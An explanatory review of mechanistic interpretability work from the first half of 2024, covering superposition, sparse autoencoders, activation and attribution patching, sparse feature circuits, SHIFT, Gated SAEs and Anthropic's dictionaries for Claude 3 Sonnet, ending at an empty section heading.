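# Mechanistic interpretability from January to June 2024: feature circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering

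## Features, sparse autoencoders and activation patching at the start of 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. Developers train neural networks on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so they can inspect every number inside a finished network and still not know why it behaves as it does. Much of the research is on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

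In the first half of 2024, researchers found ways to locate the parts of a language model that cause a given behaviour using less computation. They also split the activity of much larger models into features that people could often name, and changed what models wrote by shifting that activity along a single direction. These results built on methods developed by the end of 2023.

### Inside a transformer

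Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token it computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream at each token position is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

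Attention layers and MLP layers alternate along the residual stream. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the residual stream at one token to the stream at another. The model can make a verb agree with a subject five words back only because some head has carried forward whether the subject is singular or plural. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and adds a weighted mix of the results back to the stream. The numbers in the middle of this process are the layer's neurons. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The model's activations are the values that all these parts take on a particular text.

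### Why single neurons explain little

Studying a language model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because most of its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The approach does work in some image-recognition networks, where certain neurons respond to curves and little else. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One author also scored how well a single explanation fitted each of a set of items, without knowing which were neurons. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the rater could not form even a first guess at an explanation.

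The leading explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Some of the early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

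The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exactly right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off by training a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

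"Toy Models of Superposition" used synthetic data and called it "very unclear" how much carried over to real networks. It also offered three working definitions of a feature without settling on one. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

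They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose a text is in one of four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires on only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8). If it fires on two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.7). Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Because of this result, the team stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed ordinary models after training.

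### The standard sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, each activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximate way of doing it: a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

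f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is an activation from the language model, and f lists the strengths of the m features, with m much larger than the number of dimensions of x. E and D are matrices, and b and c are offsets; training sets all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The columns of D are the feature directions. The first term of the loss increases with the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features multiplied by a weight λ, which the researcher chooses. The columns of D must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making f smaller and the columns longer.

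Take as an example three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, and both offsets are zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and the encoder measures 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly.

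There are other ways to write the same activation. The sum 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ also comes to (2, 0), but it costs 5λ in penalty against 2λ, so training prefers the version with one feature. (The penalty also pulls the 2 slightly towards zero, a bias called shrinkage that later designs tried to remove.)

The same SAE fails when feature 2 is also present, with strength 1. Then x = (1.5, 0.87), the encoder measures 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which omits feature 2. With three directions in two dimensions, the SAE can handle only one active feature at a time. Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so several features can be active together with far less interference, but the method still depends on most features being off.

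Researchers commonly grade an SAE on two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and lower means sparser. Training uses the L1 penalty as a stand-in because L0 moves in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Let M be the model's normal loss, Z its loss when zeros replace the activation, and S its loss with the reconstruction:

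loss recovered = 1 − (S − M) / (Z − M)

If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activations set to zero and 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss. The score depends on how much zeroing raises the loss. When the increase is large, a high percentage can hide a real drop in performance.

Neither number measures whether the features make sense to a person. To judge that, people read the texts on which a feature is active, or have a language model do so. In the automated version, one model writes a description of the feature, and a model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

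### Activation patching

A feature that makes sense to a reader may still have no effect on what the model does. Activation patching tests for an effect directly by replacing one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measuring the change in the output.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate it with the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". A model that has learned English grammar should favour "is" after the first and "are" after the second. The measure of its preference is

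m = log P("are") − log P("is"),

which should be negative for the singular and positive for the plural. The researcher first runs the model on "The teachers" and stores its activations. Then comes a run on "The teacher" in which one component, say a single neuron, takes its stored plural value, while everything after it computes as usual. The neuron's effect is m in this altered run minus m in a normal run on "The teacher".

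Suppose the model normally gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05, so that m = −1.39. If patching one neuron brings both to 0.10, m rises to 0 and the neuron has an effect of 1.39. Patching a neuron with no influence on the choice would leave m unchanged. Because the two prompts differ only in grammatical number, the test picks out components that affect how the model handles number, rather than those that only help it write English in general.

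Ablation is a cruder test than activation patching. It sets a component to zero or to its average value to see what depended on it. Both methods need a separate run of the model for every component, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP\**, so testing every component of a large model takes a great many runs. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

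Activation patching can also be applied to SAE features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried this on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives someone a snack, and the model must name the recipient. They swapped Bob for another name, then patched features from the changed sentence into the original. They needed fewer patches to reproduce the model's new predictions with SAE features than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This was early evidence that SAE features could divide up a model's computation more finely than older methods.

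### What SAEs had achieved by January 2024

Cunningham and colleagues had worked with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the early layers of the residual stream, their features scored well above the alternatives on the automated test, but this lead shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer. They could not tell whether the SAEs or the test worked less well there, since late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that triggers them. The absolute scores were also modest. The first five features in one early dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

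In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a more detailed study of a simpler model, which had one layer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activations and closely studied one with 4,096 features. One feature tracked Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron tracked Arabic script in the same way, but an SAE trained on a second copy of the model, with a different random start, had a closely matching feature.

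The authors had picked that feature because it was easy to check, so their blind ratings are better evidence about the typical feature. Each feature was scored at several levels of activity, and the median score was 12, on a scale where the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but the only rater was one of the authors. The dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The authors warned against relying on such figures, because each further gain may take many more features.

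Nobody had yet shown that these methods would work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the language model itself. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, nevertheless called the next obstacle "engineering rather than science". That was optimistic, because the paper also reported a scientific gap, the lack of a systematic way to tell a good set of features from a bad one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took up the problem of size, which they described as a question the earlier work had left open.

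### The main works of January to June 2024

- March: Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published AtP\*, a more reliable form of attribution patching.
- March: Marks and colleagues published *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which traces behaviours through SAE features instead of heads or neurons.
- April: Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs, a redesign of the standard encoder.
- 27 April: Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reported that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi, under the username andyrdt (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, had described earlier experiments on 8 December 2023, but those concerned attention heads.
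- 21 May: Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.
- 23 May: Anthropic opened *Golden Gate Claude* to the public for 24 hours. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the bridge turned up. The date comes from *Timeline of Claude*, an online chronology.
- 6 June: OpenAI announced 16 million features from GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), describes the training run, which used 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.
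- 17 June: The refusal team submitted its full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which it last revised on 30 October.

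## Finding the components and features behind a behaviour

Activation patching tests one component at a time, so a full search of a large model takes too much computation. Kramár and colleagues point out that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where a node is one neuron at one token position. Testing each node requires its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of passes.

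### Attribution patching and its blind spots

Attribution patching (AtP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces those runs with an estimate based on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each internal number would change the output. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every component. AtP then multiplies each gradient by the amount that patching would change the activation:

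estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and m is the measure of the behaviour. One example is the neuron that shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are" by 1.39 when patched. If its activation is 0.5 on "The teacher" and 2.5 on "The teachers", and the gradient on "The teacher" is 0.6, AtP estimates its effect as (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 1.2. AtP needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many nodes there are.

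Researchers use AtP as a filter, ranking nodes by estimated effect and then running real activation patching from the top of the list down. This soon exposes any node whose effect AtP has overestimated. A node with a large effect and a tiny estimate is a worse problem, because it ranks too low to be patched. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses.

One problem for AtP is saturation. An attention head gives each token it can attend to a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score changes, that token's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score, measured against the other tokens, is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the other. The weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.12, a drop of about 0.88. But the slope of the curve at 8 is only about 0.0003, so the gradient gives an estimated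 drop of 0.003. AtP would rank this component as almost irrelevant, although patching it shifts most of the head's attention to other tokens.

The repair applies to queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. It recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the estimate then uses the true drop of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

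The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, it is −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10.

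The team introduced GradDrop to address this problem. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the whole indirect effect in the example runs through one layer, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. In a model with 24 layers, the average is about 0.05. This is only half the true value, but it is five times the original estimate and moves the node up the list.

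AtP with both repairs is called AtP\*. Cancellation explains at least some of the team's observed misses. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the team examined the three most important neurons that GradDrop had recovered on one pair of prompts. The direct effect was 5 times the total effect for one neuron and 12 times for another. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why AtP missed it.

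Even AtP\* can miss nodes, so Kramár and colleagues added a check that patches random subsets of nodes. For each node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a statistical test on this comparison to set an upper limit on the effect of any node outside the top of the list. This limit is reliable only if the effects of patching several nodes roughly add up.

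The team tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which country a city is in, one for Barcelona and one for Beijing. Another pair asked who received a drink in a bar. The team scored each method by the number of forward passes it needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. AtP beat every alternative, including patching nodes in random order and patching them in blocks, and AtP\* usually found important nodes that AtP had missed. Both did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages, where patching changes much more than one fact.

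The repairs are not always worth the extra computation. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs already removes much of it. When averaging this way, the authors recommend plain AtP for neurons and AtP with only the softmax repair for attention.

The word "scalable" in the title of the AtP\* paper refers to the compute the method needs. The paper uses Chinchilla 70B to illustrate the size of the search, but its experiments stopped at 12 billion parameters and could not rule out different behaviour in the largest models. They also evaluated the ranking of the nodes rather than the accuracy of the estimated effects, and did not check whether AtP\* finds the same components that researchers had identified by hand.

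### Circuits made of SAE features

A list of important neurons is hard to read if most of them are polysemantic. Marks and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of estimate to SAE features. Their first experiments used Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the output of every attention layer, the output of every MLP layer and the residual stream. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model and split each activation into SAE features plus an SAE error, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Every feature and every error becomes a node.
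2. Estimate each node's effect on the behaviour and average it over many examples.
3. Keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each link between the remaining nodes, and keep the links above a second threshold.

With the errors included, the circuit accounts for the whole activation, although nobody can say what an error node represents. The errors were not small, making up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

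AtP was accurate for most of these nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues switched to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two activations instead of taking it at only one of them. On the saturated attention score above, this method predicts a drop of about 0.93. The true drop is 0.88, and AtP predicts 0.003. Integrated gradients takes more computation because nodes that feed into one another need separate calculations.

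They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, in four kinds of sentence. The easiest were short phrases such as "The parents". In the harder ones another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". To score a circuit C, they ablated every node outside it by setting the node to its average value, and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

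where m(M) is the full model's average preference for the right verb and m(∅) is its preference with every node ablated. If these are 3.0 and 0.2, a circuit that scores 1.6 has a faithfulness of 1.4/2.8, or 0.5. A companion measure, completeness, is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. It should be close to 0, since a high value means that the circuit has left out parts that can do the task without it.

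Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating only a few of the feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, compared with hundreds of neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons.

These scores leave out the first third of the model, because early layers mostly handle particular words and the test sentences used different words from the ones that produced the circuit. The comparison also favours features, because the circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results without the error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that any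 circuit could reach.

The hand-labelled circuit covers much less of the behaviour. It has 86 nodes, deals with agreement across a relative clause, and has a faithfulness of only 0.21. The threshold was set high to keep the number of nodes manageable. The figure of under 100 nodes is an average over four kinds of sentence, so the number probably varies widely between them.

Even so, the small circuit suggests how the model might solve part of the problem. In "The girls that the teacher sees", some features detect that "girls" is plural and promote plural verbs in general. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the number of "girls" to the end of the clause, where the model must predict "has" or "have". Much of the same circuit handles agreement across a phrase such as "near the cars". This plausibly explains a fifth of the performance, but the rest has no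 explanation that is as easy to understand.

The final version by Marks and colleagues, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, kept the main Pythia results and added Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, explaining most of the behaviour took about 500 feature nodes, while explaining half of it took about 50,000 neurons. The labelled circuit grew to 223 nodes, again with a faithfulness of 0.21. It worked similarly to the earlier one, with extra features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural until the phrase ends.

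The team also automated the search for behaviours. They grouped predictions from a large body of text into thousands of clusters, such as predictions of the next number in a sequence, and computed a circuit for each cluster. The circuit for the number cluster combined general features for counting upwards with narrower ones for copying patterns. They left evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

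### Removing a bias with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to correct a classifier, with a technique called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person reviews the features behind the classifier's decisions, ablates those that should not matter, and can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

The task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed there by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

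For Pythia-70M, the circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%. Accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group of the four rose from 24.4% to 76.0% and then to 89.0%. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. In the table, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer tracks gender.

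| Accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| After ablation | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

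On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ablated 43 of 46 features, which removed the bias but also made the classifier worse at recognising professions. Another method, which classifies texts by their similarity to a list of concepts, scored 90.2%, better than the classifier did before retraining repaired the damage.

The results are good, but the task may be too easy to show that SAEs were necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, repeated the Pythia experiment using only the 10 gender features found in the token embeddings, before the model's first layer. Ablating those gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55 features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training texts, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

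According to the post, the fault lies with the dataset rather than SHIFT. Deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem and that a short list of words reveals it, whereas SHIFT is meant for signals that nobody has anticipated. Bias in Bios cannot test this advantage of SHIFT, since anyone who read a few of the training biographies would notice the pattern. A more convincing test would use a signal that no list of words can remove, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that flatters the user.

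Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the test to Gemma-2-9B and evaluated a simpler method, which trains a sparse classifier on SAE features from one layer. This method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

### Circuit finding after 2024

Sparse feature circuits require SAEs throughout the model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, another online post, describes significant problems in scaling up the method. Later work built the circuits from different components.

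In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. It produces an attribution graph, which links the words of one prompt to the model's answer through the features that were active in between. It uses cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. These transcoders learn to imitate the computation of MLP layers, so the links between their features can follow that computation. In one example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin", which suggests that the model worked out the state on the way to the answer.

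Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built on learned features hide computations that people only partly understand, and so may reflect the chosen features as well as the model. They instead changed the model itself, training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 links.

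The researchers also used one of their circuits to predict when the model would make mistakes. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, including in ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the prediction was tested on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. However, such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

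Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) challenge the comparison between features and neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier work looked for neurons in the wrong place. It used an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of the neurons' own values just after the nonlinear function.

This criticism applies to the 2024 experiment. Marks and colleagues define a neuron in a footnote as any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it, so their 1,500 "neurons" were coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream. The crowdworkers' ratings have the same weakness.

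On the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of true MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A newer estimate called RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten, removed this difference, and about 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

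The hundredfold reduction also appeared in Gemma-2-2B. Applied to the 50,000 neurons that Marks and colleagues reported for that model in their final version, it would leave about 500, the same as the number of feature nodes. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different sets of components, and the original test on Pythia-70M was not repeated. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs, which Pythia lacks, may make neurons sparser. Even so, the large advantage that Marks and colleagues reported for features seems to be due in large part to the choice of neurons.

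Even in a small circuit, a neuron may not have a clear meaning. One neuron in the Llama agreement circuit responds to plural subjects in English when its value is negative, and to Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to" when it is positive. Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question and found 257 important neurons, then picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. Those 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoders, and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

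## Building better and larger dictionaries of features

The circuits that Marks and colleagues found relied on error nodes, which hold whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct. Better SAEs would leave smaller errors. Between April and June 2024, a team at Google DeepMind improved SAE design, while teams at Anthropic and OpenAI trained far larger SAEs on commercial models.

### Shrinkage and Gated SAEs

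Standard SAEs systematically underestimate how strongly features are active, because the L1 penalty increases with the strength of each feature. Take an SAE with a single feature whose true strength is 1, and set the penalty weight λ to 1. If the encoder outputs f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + f.

The correct answer, f = 1, has a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest at f = 1/2, where it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. This bias is called shrinkage. In general, a single feature of true strength a is estimated as a − λ/2, and one weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. Lowering λ reduces the bias but leaves more features active.

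Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that the encoder does two jobs. It detects which features are present, and it estimates how strong they are. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but in estimation the penalty only causes errors. Their Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each feature:

gate: g = E(x − b) + c₁

size: s = ReLU(rE(x − b) + c₂)

A feature takes the value s if its gate is positive and zero otherwise. The gate and s use the same encoder directions E, with a learned scale r and separate learned offsets, so the design adds only two parameters per feature.

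Suppose interference gives an absent feature a reading of up to 0.4. A standard encoder can remove this with an offset of −0.4, but a true strength of 1 then becomes 0.6. Rescaling can correct the value at one strength but not at others. A Gated SAE can apply the offset only in the gate and leave the size unchanged, so 0.4 becomes 0, while 1 stays 1 and 2 stays 2.

The gate is a step function, which passes no gradient back, so it needs its own training signal. The loss has three terms:

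- The reconstruction error of the SAE's actual output, which trains the sizes and the dictionary.
- λ times the sum of the positive gate values, which keeps few gates open. The sizes carry no penalty.
- The error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as if they were feature strengths. This rewards the gates for opening on features that help to rebuild the activation. Without it, the penalty would be the only signal reaching the gate's offset, and would always push towards closing it.

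The second reconstruction term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values do not distort the dictionary. Letting this term update the decoder reduced performance.

Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the compute for each training step, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. They tested a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, training SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in the two larger models. Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site. At many sites, they needed only half as many active features to recover the same share of the loss.

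Gated SAEs also removed the shrinkage, but this explains little of the gain. The team took a standard SAE for the one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the standard and gated SAEs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better directions.

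Some of the remaining gap may arise because standard SAEs tend to have many barely active features, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning after training, which takes little compute, might help. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later supported this with the finding that training a standard SAE with a low penalty and cutting off weak activations afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty.

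It is less clear whether the features became easier to understand. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of SAE each feature came from. They gave 2 points for an interpretable feature, 1 for "maybe" and 0 for an uninterpretable one. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). This is reasonable evidence that gated features are no worse, but it does not establish that they are better.

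### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues kept the standard design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but made the dictionaries much larger. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose this location because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features.

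The compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute allows either a larger dictionary or longer training. The team varied both and found that, with the best split, the loss fell roughly as a power law, with each tenfold increase in compute reducing it by about the same factor. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these scaling laws to set the length of the largest run and the learning rates. The laws predict training loss, but the team had only informal evidence that a lower loss meant more interpretable features.

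In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained share, up to 35%, is large for a method meant to account for what the model computes.

Many features were also dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones (roughly 12 million).

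### Evidence that the features mean something

To test specificity, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well a feature's description fitted the texts that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, while weak ones tended to occur on related subjects. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to describe, so the scores are weak evidence of how specific a typical feature is.

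It was harder to test the opposite, whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. As a basic check, the team tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature each time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

The most detailed case is a feature for errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Clamping the feature to a high value made Claude produce an error message for correct code, which is evidence that the model uses the feature. The team suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error.

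Another feature, which tracked addition, was active on the name of a function that added two numbers and on the name of a second function that did nothing except call the first. The second function contained no plus sign, so the feature wasn't just responding to that symbol.

The features could still have been copies of individual neurons, which can be found without an SAE. The team compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also used Claude 3 Opus to run the automated explanation test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. These results are better evidence than the four chosen examples, because nobody selected the features for being clear.

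Features also appeared as intermediate steps in the model's computation. The team gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects when ablated represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers.

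Looking only at the most active features would have missed most of this. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Eight of the top ten features by a gradient-based estimate, similar to attribution patching, were among the ten with the largest true effects, compared with three of the ten most active. When the question was about the team's biggest rival, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the features represent steps in the reasoning and not just the general subject.

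Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". Comparing "Sacramento" with a different wrong answer could bring up vaguer features, about trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. They suspected that the relevant computation happened in layers these SAEs did not cover.

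### What the dictionaries left out

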